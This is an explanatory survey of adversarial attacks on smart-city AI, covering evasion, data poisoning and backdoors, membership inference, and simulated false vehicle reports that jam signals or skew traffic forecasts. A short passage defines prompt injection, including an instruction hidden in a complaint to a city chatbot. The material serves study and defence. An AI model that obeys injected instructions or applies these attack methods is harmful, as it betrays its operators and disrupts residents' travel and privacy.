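# Adversarial attacks on smart city systems and their consequences for privacy and the economy

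## City AI systems and the ways they can be attacked

A smart city system combines the sensors, software and equipment that a city uses to run a service such as traffic signals, street cameras, electricity or water. Many now contain artificial intelligence, usually a machine-learning model, which is a program that engineers fit to past examples and then use to label or predict new ones. *Developing Future Human-Centered Smart Cities* (Ahmad, Maabreh and colleagues, 2020) lists uses including traffic estimation, crime prediction, water management, waste sorting and the control of heating and lighting in buildings.

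People who attack such systems can hold up an ambulance by faking a traffic queue at a junction, learn where somebody sleeps and works from copied camera footage, or force a power cut that costs money for every hour it lasts. Two research communities study these attacks. One works on the weaknesses of machine-learning models, mostly in laboratories, while the other, which is much older, works on the security of computers and industrial equipment. They often use the same words for different things.

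### One junction in five steps

At a signalled junction, an AI system starts with sensing. A camera on a pole films the approach road, and at some junctions a radio receiver also collects vehicle-to-infrastructure (V2I) messages, in which cars report their position, speed or place in a queue. In the inference step, a vision model marks each vehicle in the picture and outputs a count, such as eleven cars waiting on the northern arm. In the decision step, a signal controller, which is a computer in a roadside cabinet or a traffic centre, compares the queues and extends the green for the longest. The physical action step follows, when the lights change and the drivers move off. In the storage step, footage, counts and sometimes number plates go to a server, where engineers use them for planning and for training the next version of the model.

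At the sensing step, an attacker can place a printed pattern in the camera's view, aim a bright light at the lens, or transmit vehicle-to-infrastructure (V2I) reports for cars that do not exist. At the inference step, an attacker can give the model an input that exploits a quirk in what it learned. Someone may have planted that quirk months earlier by tampering with the training images.

At the decision step, an attacker who gets onto the network between camera and controller can replace the count of eleven with a zero or rewrite the timing rules. At the action step, an intruder can command the lamps directly, with no model involved. Signal cabinets usually hold a separate hardware monitor that sets the lamps flashing if two conflicting directions turn green together, so it is easier to cause delays than a collision. At the storage step, an attacker who copies the records can reconstruct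 a person's pattern of life, which is the routine revealed by repeated observations of where they go and when. An attacker who alters the records corrupts the next model engineers train on them.

Wang, Ko and colleagues (2023) describe similar points of attack for computer-controlled machinery in general in *Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems*. Their attacker can enter through the sensors, the actuators (the parts that move or switch something), the network or the model, but reaches the model's input and output only indirectly, through the equipment and the network. They add that operators keep connecting old industrial devices to office networks, and that many of these devices have too little security to stop someone altering the data they send.

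The same five steps, with some changes, describe the other city systems. In camera surveillance, a police officer may take the place of the junction's controller. Route guidance senses through phones and cars, and its physical action is thousands of drivers changing their routes. Electricity and water utilities read meters and pressure gauges, forecast demand, and open valves or switch supply. Emergency services receive calls and alarms and send crews. A city chatbot senses only text, and it acts by answering a resident or filing a request with a department.

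### Three classes of attack

An input attack causes an AI model to make errors by manipulating its inputs or training data, without breaking into the computer that runs it. For example, a café owner who wants drivers to wait longer outside could hang a patterned banner beside the junction. If the banner stops the traffic camera's AI model from detecting the cars near it, the signal controller will give that road a short green light.

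A system intrusion is unauthorised access to the devices, accounts or networks around the model. In this version, the café owner logs in to the controller with a stolen password and manually shortens the green light. The attack works even though the vision model counts every car correctly.

In an AI-assisted attack, the attacker uses AI as a tool, whether or not the target contains any. For example, a fraudster might use a language model to write a hundred tailored emails to the staff of a water company whose twenty-year-old billing software contains no AI.

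One attack can carry two labels, because "AI-assisted" describes the attacker's tool, while "input attack" and "system intrusion" describe how the attacker gets in. If an employee answers the fraudster's email with a password, a system intrusion follows. An intruder can also use stolen access to feed a model false readings. A study that starts from the false readings assumes the break-in has succeeded and does not measure how hard it would be.

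Many published lists of "smart city attacks" don't separate these kinds of attack, partly because *adversarial* means exploiting the way a model learned in machine learning but just means hostile elsewhere. In a passage on adversarial attacks against machine-learning models, Ahmad and colleagues give the example of an attacker who turns off an autonomous car on a highway and demands money to restart it. That is extortion, most plausibly through a system intrusion, and it doesn't require a model to make an error. "AI threat" is ambiguous too. The title *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026) suggests attacks carried out with AI, but the survey also covers ways of fooling and corrupting AI models. Lists that group attacks by what they affect (the signals, the meters, the data) also put an attack that uses a banner in the same row as one that uses a stolen password.

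Some catalogues define attacks on AI more narrowly. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, covers only eleven attacks, all specific to AI systems. It links each to a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. At the junction, those losses would be leaked footage, a wrong count and a model too overloaded to answer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the latest final edition of a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It leaves attacks on the platforms that AI runs on to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. The preliminary draft of NIST's Cyber AI Profile, a set of guidelines for organisations, also treats securing AI systems and thwarting AI-enabled attacks as separate but overlapping areas.

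The distinction matters most when somebody has to fix the problem, because strengthening the password and retraining the model to handle the banner are separate fixes that can't replace each other.

### The main terms

The 2025 edition is still the reference for definitions. NIST (2026) released a draft successor in November that focuses on agentic systems (AI that takes actions by itself) and invited comments until 18 December.

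Vassilev and colleagues use "evasion" to mean an attack on a model already in service. The attacker alters an input so that the model gives a wrong output, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. The café owner's banner is an attempt at evasion.

Data poisoning happens earlier, during training, when an attacker controls part of the data that a model learns from and uses it to cause later errors. In a backdoor attack, which is one type of poisoning, the model behaves normally until its input contains a pattern the attacker chose. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs some control over the training process. The real cases they give involve Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and a malware classification service, all of which were continually updated on material that outsiders submitted. Some city and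 industrial systems are also retrained on new data. For example, operators often retrain the detectors that watch for attacks on industrial equipment because the plant's normal readings drift, and an attacker who imitates faulty sensors during retraining can teach the detector to ignore a later attack.

Prompt injection is an attack on language models. Software combines a developer's instructions with text from a less trusted source, and the model may follow commands hidden in that text. The injection is direct if the attacker is the person using the system, and indirect if the attacker plants the text in something the model will read, such as a web page. For example, a resident could hide an instruction in a complaint that a city chatbot will summarise.

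Attackers use membership inference to work out whether a given person's data went into a model or a published statistic. It works on models because training lowers their *loss*, a number that measures how wrong their output is, especially on the training examples. In one of the simplest versions, the attacker compares the loss on a person's record with the average loss on training records, and guesses that the record was in the training data if its loss is lower. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a city trained a model only on records of passengers of its transport service for disabled people, knowing that a neighbour's record was in the data would reveal the neighbour's disability.

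False data injection means sending fabricated measurements or reports to a system that acts on them. The term comes from research on power grids and has no entry in the NIST glossary. False data injection overlaps with evasion, but it need not exploit any quirk of a model. The system only has to accept the false data, so a false meter reading can mislead a plain formula as easily as a neural network. The class of attack depends on how the data enters the system. A false V2I report from the attacker's own transmitter is an input attack, while a false reading from a hijacked meter begins with a system intrusion.

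### Why adversarial examples work

Researchers usually write the search for an adversarial example as an optimisation problem. Let *x* be the original input, for instance a picture of a car as a long list of pixel values. Let *y* be the correct answer and *L* the model's loss. The attacker looks for a change *d* that solves

$$\max_{d}\; L(x+d,\,y) \quad \text{subject to } |d_i| \le e \text{ for every pixel } i.$$

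The attacker alters the input to raise the loss that the model was trained to minimize, making the model as wrong as possible without changing any pixel by more than *e*. The research that introduced the term "adversarial example" instead looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label.

A linear detector shows why a small *e* can be enough. Suppose the detector multiplies each of 1,000 pixels by a weight, adds up the results, and reports a car if the total score is above zero. Each weight is 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the attacker may move each by 0.05, a barely visible amount. To lower the score, the attacker darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens the others. Each pixel then contributes a drop of 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, which is almost nothing, but there are a thousand of them and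 they all push the same way:

$$1{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.5.$$

A car that scored 0.3 now scores −0.2, and the detector misses it.

Random noise of the same strength would shift the score far less. If each pixel moved up or down by 0.05 with equal probability, the contributions would mostly cancel, and the typical shift in the score would be about 0.016, roughly thirty times smaller. So a detector can cope well with rain, dust and grainy images and still fail when an attacker chooses a change of the same size. The gap also widens with the number of pixels, and a real camera image has millions.

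Modern vision models are not linear, but the same reasoning applies to small steps. An attacker who has the model can compute its gradient for any picture, which shows which way to change each pixel to raise the loss and how steeply the loss will rise. The gradient takes the place of the weights used above. The fast gradient sign method takes one step in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and brings the change back within the limit *e* whenever a step exceeds it. The best-known defence, adversarial training, adds pictures altered in this way to the training data with their correct labels, but Vassilev and colleagues report that it requires a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

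Attackers on a street can rarely edit a camera's pixels, but they can change an object that the camera films from varying distances and angles and in varying light. Researchers therefore often optimise the average loss over many simulated views instead of a single picture. They also tend to limit the area of the change rather than the change to each pixel. This produces an adversarial patch, a printed or worn pattern that can be as conspicuous as the designer likes and makes a vision model miss or mislabel an object. Clothing that hides its wearer from person detectors uses such patterns.

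Attacks on sensor readings face a different kind of limit. Wang and colleagues give the example of an acid tank, where a falsified level must not exceed the highest level that the system monitors. Because the attacker has fewer values to alter and tighter rules about what they may be, combining small changes has less effect than it does in a thousand-pixel image.

### What the attacker knows

To compute a gradient, an attacker must know the model's internal parameters. Attacks that use this knowledge are called white-box, and those that don't are called black-box. NIST defines white-box more broadly, to include knowledge of the training data and the model's design, and calls the cases in between gray-box. Vassilev and colleagues say white-box attacks require very strong assumptions, and researchers study them mainly to learn how a system would perform against the worst possible attacker.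 Wang and colleagues exclude white-box attacks from their survey because they consider them less realistic against deployed equipment.

Black-box attackers mainly use queries or transfer. In a query attack, they send inputs to the model and adjust them according to its outputs. Recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. This approach suits an online service or a chatbot but is poorly suited to a traffic junction, where a person on the pavement sees only the lamps change, some time later and for several possible reasons. In a transfer attack, they train or obtain a substitute model, run a white-box attack on it and try the result on the target. This works surprisingly often, apparently because different models trained for the same task learn overlapping boundaries between labels. If a city has bought a detector built on a freely available model, the substitute may be very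 similar to the detector, in which case keeping the parameters secret offers little protection.

Real attackers may use simpler methods than these. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages (fake websites that collect passwords), in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images, without any optimisation. In another case, US prosecutors said a man had worn wigs to get past a face-recognition check as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

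### What each kind of evidence can show

Simulations can estimate the effects of attacks that would be too dangerous to test on live roads, such as how delay grows with the share of false V2I reports or how a bad forecast spreads from one district to the next. They assume that the attacker gets in, and usually that no operator intervenes, so the results describe the damage from a successful attack but not how likely an attack is to succeed.

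Physical experiments test whether an attack survives printing, distance, daylight and a real lens. They usually measure the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack has its intended effect. This rate depends heavily on what the study counts as a trial. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026), a survey, notes that surveillance systems rarely just run a detector on isolated frames. Suppose a patch hides its wearer in 90% of frames, and the camera records ten frames a second. If each frame were an independent trial, the chance of staying hidden for three seconds would be 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%. Successive frames resemble each other, so the real chance would be higher, but it could still be well below the 90% measured per frame.

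Inspection means examining equipment that a city has installed. Unlike a simulation or a laboratory test, it can establish that a given camera or controller accepted commands from strangers on a given date. It does not establish whether anyone would exploit the weakness, or what would happen to traffic if they did.

Only an incident report shows that somebody carried out an attack, but incidents are recorded only when someone notices them. Break-ins are more likely to be recorded because they leave traces in logs or are meant for an audience. The intrusions into Tehran's traffic cameras and into talking crosswalk buttons in the United States both left evidence. If an input attack used a banner to make a detector undercount cars for a week, the result would look like a badly tuned traffic signal. The scarcity of input attacks in incident records is therefore some evidence that they are rare,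 but it is weaker than it first seems.

Privacy measurements show how many people an attacker could identify from a particular dataset or model, or how much the attacker could learn about each person. They don't show whether anyone has tried to do this. A determined attacker may be able to learn more by combining the data with other sources.

Economic estimates are mostly multiplication. If an attack delays 10,000 drivers by ten minutes each and an hour of a driver's time is worth 20 dollars, the cost is about 33,000 dollars. Such estimates are useful for comparing scenarios and finding which assumption matters most. Calculating an expected yearly loss also requires the probability of the attack, and nobody has a good figure for that for most attacks on city AI.

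## Simulations of false vehicle reports at traffic signals

Adaptive traffic signals adjust their timing to the traffic around them. Many use wire loops under the road at the stop line, which register a car only once it has arrived. A car that sends vehicle-to-infrastructure (V2I) reports can transmit its position and speed from about 300 metres away, so the signal can adjust its timing before the car arrives. But a city that relies on these reports has to trust equipment that belongs to drivers.

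### Planning a green light from vehicle reports

The US Department of Transportation sponsored an early design, the Intelligent Traffic Signal System (I-SIG), which its developers tested at real junctions in Arizona and California. A roadside computer receives each car's position and speed and estimates when the car will reach the stop line. A car 150 metres away travelling at 15 metres per second should arrive in ten seconds. The computer then sorts the cars by arrival time and by movement, which is a car's intended path, such as a left turn from the north. A standard four-way junction has eight movements with their own signals.

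Next, an algorithm searches for the plan with the lowest total delay. A car's delay is the time it takes to get through the junction minus the time it would take on an empty road with no red lights. The algorithm plans in stages, alternating between the two streets that cross. In each stage, it chooses the order and length of the green lights, within fixed minimum and maximum times. The signal carries out the first stage, and then the algorithm plans again using new reports.

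The algorithm can in principle plan as many stages as it takes to clear every car, but it must finish planning within the shortest permitted green light, usually five to seven seconds. Planning three stages took more than three seconds on the developers' roadside hardware, so they set the limit at two. This was a sensible choice for traffic in which all vehicle reports are true, since planning two stages instead of five adds only about 6.5% to total delay.

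### One false car

In *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (2018), Chen, Yin and colleagues examined how one attacker's car could affect I-SIG. The car, which might be parked at a petrol station beside the junction, has valid credentials and signs its messages correctly but reports a false trajectory. The team took 873 snapshots of simulated traffic at a typical American junction, most with around 100 cars. For each snapshot, they tried every false trajectory available to the attacker and kept the one that caused the most delay.

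Total delay rose in 99.9% of the snapshots, by an average of 68.1%. One car in a hundred could have this much influence on an algorithm that minimises everybody's delay because the plan was limited to two stages, which gives each movement only one green. The software first looks for plans that leave the fewest cars unserved, then compares their delays. If a car claims that it will arrive very late, the plan has to hold the green for it.

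Suppose 20 cars are waiting on the side street, and serving a late, falsely reported car means holding the main street's green for another 25 seconds. That adds 20 × 25 = 500 seconds of delay. Making the late car wait for the next green might add 40 seconds. An algorithm that could plan a second green for the same movement would make the car wait, but the two-stage version cannot plan one, so it extends the current green. Chen and colleagues call this the "last vehicle advantage".

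When the researchers let the signal-control algorithm plan five stages, the average increase in delay caused by the attack fell from 68.1% to 11.5%. The attack success rate hardly changed, at 96.4%, because they counted any increase in delay as a success.

To compare the attacked system with having no I-SIG at all, they combined the 68.1% with the 26.6% reduction in delay that earlier tests had credited to I-SIG. If delay without the system is 1, then

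$$(1-0.266)\times(1+0.681)=0.734\times1.681=1.234,$$

so drivers under attack lose 23.4% more time than they would if the city had never installed the system. The calculation joins results from different junctions, and the 26.6% is itself uncertain. Huang, Chen and colleagues, in *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic*, a 2021 follow-up, cite a maximum saving of 16.33% from the original I-SIG research. With that figure the attacked system would be about 41% worse than none.

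The follow-up by Huang and colleagues also dropped the 2018 assumption that the attacker knew I-SIG's algorithm and could run a copy of it. Their attacker had only the cars' messages and the signal's broadcasts of its own timing, which anyone with a receiver could collect. The attacker trained a simple model on 30 hours of simulated data to predict green lights, then used it to choose false reports. Delay rose by 19% with one false trajectory at a time and by 23% with several. Whether this cancels I-SIG's benefit depends on which estimate of that benefit is right. If I-SIG cuts delay by 16.33%, a 19% increase returns it almost exactly to its level without the system. If I-SIG cuts delay by 26.6%, delay would still be about 13% lower than without the system.

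Chen and colleagues' most alarming result comes from a separate experiment, in which 22% of vehicles took over seven minutes to make a half-minute trip. The team modelled a real junction, filmed its traffic for an hour to get realistic numbers, and repeated the attack at every planning round. Only 75% of the simulated cars had radios, and the algorithm planned five stages.

I-SIG estimates the positions of cars without radios. If a car with a radio reports that it has stopped far back in a lane, the software infers that a queue fills the space in front of it. One false report can add a line of nonexistent cars to the estimate. In the simulations, false reports raised total delay over an hour by 182% on average. Queues in the left-turn lanes grew until they spilled into the lanes beside them and blocked the road. In one run, nearly 600 cars arrived on one approach after the jam began. About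 half took nearly three minutes to get through, and 22% took more than seven.

Planning further ahead removed most of the damage when every car had a radio, but in this mixed traffic it increased the damage. With two stages, the same repeated attack added 62%. A five-stage plan can postpone some cars to a later green, and the attacker can then delay them again.

### What became of I-SIG

Drivers never faced this attack on any scale, because the system was barely deployed. Tampa, Florida, was supposed to run it as part of a federal trial of connected vehicles. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program* (2018), the plan was to equip about 1,600 cars, 10 buses and 10 trolleys. That was too few for the signals to work at their full potential, so the organisers sought money for video detectors to count other vehicles.

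Balke and Simek (2022), in *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program Independent Evaluation*, found that the Tampa team could not get I-SIG fully working during the trial's main phase, though it was still trying. Balke and Simek also saw little evidence that the trial had much effect on traffic, partly because of the missing applications and partly because the pandemic had changed how people travelled.

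The radio standard used in the trial is also being phased out. The US communications regulator, the FCC (2024), noted that services once planned for it "had not come to fruition in the 20 years" since it received its frequencies. Roadside units that use it must shut down on 14 December 2026, and an FCC notice (2025) limits new licences to a cellular replacement called C-V2X. Changing the radio does not prevent a correctly signed message from containing a false position, but it does mean that the 2018 results describe a design from an earlier generation.

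### False queues at a learned controller

Much of the newer research uses reinforcement learning instead of a planning algorithm. A program repeatedly controls a simulated junction, receives a score for each decision, and gradually adjusts to earn higher scores. Its design consists of the state (the information the program receives), the action (the options available to it) and the reward (the score).

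Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, attacked a controller of this type. Its state is 16 numbers, which are the queue length and the waiting time of the first car in each of eight lanes. Its action is to choose one of eight phases, each a set of green lights that don't conflict, for the next ten seconds. The reward for that choice is

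$$r=\frac{W_{\text{before}}-W_{\text{after}}}{200}+\frac{Q_{\text{before}}-Q_{\text{after}}}{40},$$

where *W* is the waiting time of the first cars in all the lanes added together, in seconds, and *Q* is the total number of cars in the queues. Dividing by 200 and 40 puts the two on a similar scale. If *W* falls from 120 to 80 seconds and *Q* falls from 14 cars to 10, the reward is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. During training the reports are always true, so the controller has no reason to learn that a long queue might be imaginary.

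The simulation models a real junction in Cologne and its traffic. Without an attack, the average wait was 5.3 seconds, compared with 38.9 seconds when the lights followed a fixed schedule.

The attacker can falsify reports from only one of the four approaches. It can add imaginary cars to that approach's two signal-controlled lanes, up to a limit, but it cannot hide real ones. Saleh and colleagues compared attackers who knew different amounts about the controller. Most of their averages come from eight runs with different random traffic, but those for the two attacks that use the controller's internal parameters come from a separate set of ten runs.

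| Attack | What the attacker knows | Average wait, up to 10 false cars a lane | Average wait, up to 20 false cars a lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.3 s | 5.3 s |
| Random inflation | Nothing | 9.8 s | 16.2 s |
| Learned copy of the controller | Its own approach's queues and waits, and the phase chosen | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
| Learned copy of the controller | All the reports, and the phase chosen | 16.7 s | 26.7 s |
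| Maximum inflation | Nothing | 17.5 s | 28.4 s |
| White-box, inflation only | The controller's parameters | 17.0 s | – |
| White-box, no realistic limits | The controller's parameters | 56.4 s | – |

An attacker who knows nothing about the controller and always claims the longest permitted queue does as well as one who has the controller's parameters. The attacker can change only two numbers, and can only increase them. Because a longer reported queue attracts more green time, the right choice is nearly always the maximum, which an attacker can work out without knowing how the controller is set up. Access to the model matters much more in attacks on images, where the attacker needs the gradient to decide in which direction to change each of thousands of pixels.

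Random inflation causes less delay than maximum inflation because most of its reports are below the limit. With a limit of 20 cars a lane, it caused about as much delay as maximum inflation did with a limit of 10, which is roughly what one would expect if a random report averages half the limit.

The learned copies support the same conclusion. The copy trained on reports from one approach to the junction predicted 79% of the controller's choices, and the copy trained on all the reports predicted 99%, yet they did similar damage. With a copy, the attacker can send false reports in about 77% of decisions instead of all of them, and can choose between disrupting the junction and gaining green time. Saleh and colleagues also tried attacking only when the controller's decision looked close, which happened in about 4% of decisions, but the average wait stayed at 5.2 seconds.

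The 56-second figure is a theoretical ceiling. To reach it, an attacker must raise or lower all 16 numbers, which includes erasing real queues on streets where it has no transmitter. False reports from one approach can't do that. An attacker who could do it would probably have already broken into the roadside computer, and could then interfere with the signal more directly.

When an attacker reported up to ten false cars per lane, the average wait on the other three approaches rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds, while the wait on the attacker's own approach fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds. The attacker's approach also went from 46% to 66% of the green time. The lights changed less often, so the extra delay came from holding one green too long, not from time lost to yellow lights.

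For most drivers this would be a nuisance, and a much smaller one than the seven-minute trips in the I-SIG experiment. The controller that Saleh and colleagues studied in detail was also among the more vulnerable ones. When they trained five controllers separately and attacked each with up to ten false cars a lane, the average wait was 11.9 seconds. Even with 20 false cars a lane, the main controller's wait of 27 to 28 seconds was shorter than the fixed timetable's 38.9. The comparison may overstate the learned controller's advantage, because the timetable's wait was seven times as long as the controller's without an attack, which suggests the timetable may not have been well tuned to the junction. Still, an operator who noticed the attack and switched this simulated junction to its fixed timetable would have lengthened the wait.

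A simulation of one junction cannot show what happens at neighbouring ones. A long queue can block the junction behind it, as left-turn queues blocked the road in the I-SIG experiment, or the neighbouring signals might absorb the delay. Real drivers would also start to avoid the street. The simulation assumes that the controller depends entirely on V2I reports, but after what happened in Tampa, few junctions seem likely to do so soon.

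### Drivers who cooperate

*Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (Qu, Tang and Ma, 2021) describes a larger simulation, with 493 vehicles on a road network based on Monaco's. Deep reinforcement learning controlled the signals at 30 junctions. Thirty randomly chosen vehicles colluded, and each could pose as up to ten vehicles. The attack was designed to save the colluding vehicles time, and it slowed the others as a side effect.

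Qu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the cheating vehicles too, so that they could coordinate. The cheating vehicles' average wait fell from 15.3 seconds to 1.2, a reduction of 92.5%. The other vehicles' average wait rose from 25.3 seconds to about 41, although that figure varied a lot between runs.

As in Cologne, the crude method was nearly as good. When every cheat claimed to be ten vehicles all the time, their average wait fell to 2.0 seconds, a saving 94% as large as the coordinated strategy's. Coordination helps a little because two cheats can reach the same junction from different directions, and if both make the maximum claim, each competes with the other's imaginary cars. This happens more often in larger groups, and Qu and colleagues found that the average saving per cheat shrank as the group grew.

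The coordinated strategy would also be slow to learn on real roads. Learning it took about 3,000 rounds of simulated traffic, and Qu and colleagues estimate that 1,000 rounds would take at least a year there. They suggest updating the controller often, so that attackers have to start again. Huang and colleagues propose adding random variation to the signal's timing to make it harder to copy, though this would make the signal somewhat less efficient even on days without an attack. Both ideas could hinder an attacker who needs to study the controller, but an attacker who claims the maximum every time doesn't need to.

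### What signing the messages can and cannot do

The system designed for American connected vehicles includes a defence against forged messages. Each car uses digital certificates to sign its reports, and the roadside computer checks the signature before acting. This check blocks reports from senders without a certificate and detects any report altered in transit.

A signature shows only that a certified device sent the message, so a signed message can still give a false location for the car. Chen and colleagues assumed that signing worked perfectly, but their attack still succeeded because the attacker owned a certified car and had tampered with its equipment. Car owners have enough time and physical access to do this.

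Signing can limit how many cars an attacker can pretend to be. If the signal counts certificates, faking ten cars requires ten certificates. Attacks that use many false identities are called Sybil attacks. *Detection of malicious data in vehicular ad-hoc networks for traffic signal control applications* (Płaczek and Bernas, 2017) had already examined ways to detect them at traffic signals. Saleh and colleagues do not specify how many certificates their attack needs. One compromised device is enough if it reports the queue for a whole approach, but the attacker needs several identities if the signal counts individual cars. Saleh and colleagues do not claim that one certified car could pass for ten or twenty.

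Qu and colleagues assume that a vehicle might hold several certificates, and they call for stricter certification, though they expect privacy concerns to make it difficult. A car that always signed with the same identity could not easily pose as ten cars, but anyone with a few receivers around the city could record where it routinely travels.

Limiting each car to one identity would not have prevented these attacks on I-SIG either. The false late arrival required only one identity, as did the imaginary queue in mixed traffic, because the software itself added the other cars to the queue.

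Checking the reports against data the attacker doesn't control looks more promising. Chen and colleagues suggest using the loops many cities already have under the stop line, or cameras if the loops don't provide enough detail. Tampa wanted its video detectors to make up for a shortage of equipped cars, but they would also have provided a second traffic count, so an attacker would have had to fool the cameras too. Saleh and colleagues add some cheaper checks, such as rejecting a queue that grows faster than cars could physically arrive. Neither team tested these defences, and Saleh and colleagues note that a fair test would need an attacker who adapts to them.

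### Spotting an attack from the traffic

A city could also watch road traffic for signs that something is wrong with a signal. This appeals to transport departments that can't inspect the data their signals send and receive, for instance because the signals use a public mobile network.

*Machine Learning for Cyber-Attack Identification from Traffic Flows* (Zhou, Jacquet and colleagues, 2025) simulated attacks on traffic signals in Daytona Beach, Florida. For an hour at a time, the attacker turned the lights at the busiest junction all green or all red at random. This requires breaking into the signal system and is much cruder than sending false V2I reports. In most real signal cabinets, the hardware would block the all-green state. The team then trained models to tell attacked traffic from normal traffic using measurements such as the length of jams and the longest time a car stood still.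 The best conventional method they tried, a random forest, was right 75.7% of the time, while a neural network that processed ten seconds of traffic data at once reached 81.5%.

*Explainable Machine Learning for Cyberattack Identification from Traffic Flows* (Zhou, Jacquet and colleagues, 2025) reports a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.92 for the neural network. The team labelled normal traffic 1 and attacked traffic 0, and precision and recall conventionally describe the category labelled 1, so these figures probably measure how well the network identified normal traffic rather than attacks. If so, 84% of the windows it classified as normal were normal, and it found 92% of the normal windows.

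If the figures describe normal traffic, the network recognised 92 of every 100 normal windows and raised a false alarm on the other 8. A precision of 0.84 means it also passed about 17.5 attacked windows as normal, making 25.5 errors in all. If those errors are 18.5% of the total, there were about 138 windows, 38 of them attacked, and the network missed 17.5 of those 38, or nearly half. If the figures describe attacked traffic instead, the same arithmetic implies that the network caught 92% of attacked windows but raised a false alarm on nearly half of the normal ones.

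Even the lower false-alarm rate, 8%, would produce about 690 false alarms a day at a single junction, since a day contains 8,640 ten-second windows. A city could wait for several suspicious windows in a row before alerting anyone, but it would then react more slowly, and a ten-minute traffic jam would still trigger a false alarm because it would look suspicious throughout. In *Detecting Switching Attacks On Traffic Flow Regulation For Changing Driving Patterns*, which covers the signals that let cars onto freeways, Ghosh and Roy (2025) first choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, such as 15%, and then set the alarm threshold to match. A lower rate requires a higher threshold, which lets more attacks through.

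Zhou and colleagues traced the network's mistakes to two situations. Some occurred after a disruption, when the signal was working normally again but the queues had not yet cleared. Others occurred during attacks in light traffic, when there were too few cars to form a jam.

False V2I reports could be especially hard to spot in light traffic, because the resulting waits can still be ordinary for a red light. When Saleh and colleagues reduced traffic at the Cologne junction by 20%, up to 20 false cars per lane raised the average wait from 2.9 to 20.9 seconds, the largest relative increase at any traffic level they tested.

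## Simulations of false data in traffic forecasts and route guidance

A traffic signal reacts to the cars around one junction, but navigation services and traffic control centres need to predict traffic speeds on every road in a network, often up to an hour ahead. False sensor data in these forecasts can affect drivers who never pass the sensor.

### How a false reading spreads

Many forecasting models are graph neural networks, which represent the road network as a graph where each sensor is a point and lines join sensors on connected stretches of road. Jams spread from one stretch to the next, so a slow reading at one sensor helps predict the speed at its neighbours. The model therefore combines each sensor's readings with those of its neighbours, usually several times.

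Suppose traffic is passing a row of sensors at 60 mph, and a simple model repeatedly replaces the value at each sensor with 60% of that value plus 20% of each neighbour's value. If an attacker makes one sensor report 30 mph, the first round gives 42 mph there and 54 mph at the two sensors next to it. The second round gives 46.8 mph at the false sensor, 52.8 mph at its neighbours and 58.8 mph two sensors away. Real models learn their weights from data and also use earlier readings, but *Adversarial Diffusion Attacks on Graph-based Traffic Prediction Models* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2021) describes the same pattern, with strong effects on neighbours and slight ones two steps away.

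In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models*, Liu, Liu and Jiang (2022) simulated false speed readings using records from 325 road sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area. Changing the speeds at a tenth of the sensors by less than 50% reduced forecast accuracy in the morning peak by 60.4% at those sensors and by up to about 47% at neighbouring ones. They also report that attacking a tenth of the sensors can raise the average error across a network from 2.0 to 6.1 mph.

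A tenth of 325 sensors is more than 30, which is a lot to tamper with. Zhang (2026) argues in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* that a real attacker would control only a few sensors and would want to make one route look slow. In Zhang's simulations, the attacker falsified readings from five connected sensors and the ones next to them to imitate the gradual start of a real jam.

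On one Bay Area freeway where traffic was moving at 68 mph, false readings of about 59 mph made an undefended model forecast 31 mph. At that speed, a five-mile trip would take 9.7 minutes instead of 4.4. Zhang's figure of a 26% longer trip instead matches the 54 mph forecast of a model trained to resist this attack. The average error across the network barely changed, so an operator who watched only that average would have missed the attack.

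Here the attacker controlled the sensors on the road whose forecast was wrong and knew the model's parameters. Attacks designed on a substitute model did less damage but still worked. In a related test, attacking the sensors with the most connections on a public road map caused the largest error in three of four cases. Access to the equipment mattered more than inside knowledge of the model, as it did with false queues at a junction.

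### Poisoning the training data

An attacker who poisons the training data instead faces a problem with two levels. Let *x* be the training data and *S*(*x*) the model that the operator gets by training on it. Finding *S*(*x*) is the inner problem. The attacker's outer problem is

$$\min_x\;|S(x)-y^*|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x-\bar{x}\|\le\delta,$$

where *y*\* is the model the attacker wants, *x̄* is the original data and *δ* limits the total change. For example, suppose an operator predicts a trip's length by averaging ten records of 20 minutes each, and the attacker wants a prediction of 23. Changing one record to 50 minutes would work, but it would stand out. If no record may change by more than five minutes, the attacker can raise six of them to 25.

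Training is rarely as simple as taking an average, so attackers usually follow a gradient that measures how the trained model changes with each record. Transport models often include fixed limits, such as a minimum green time, where the model's response can change abruptly and have no gradient. *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with a one-sided slope, which can still exist at such points.

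Their small experiment targeted a model that predicts whether a car will change lanes from its sideways speed and the gap to the car ahead. The model gave the gap nearly twice as much weight as the speed, and the attacker made the weights equal by slightly changing four records. The study does not give the total number of records, so the share altered is unknown. It also reports no loss of accuracy and no effect on traffic. The result shows that an attacker can change a simple model's weights as intended, but a lane-change model with equal weights might still work quite well.

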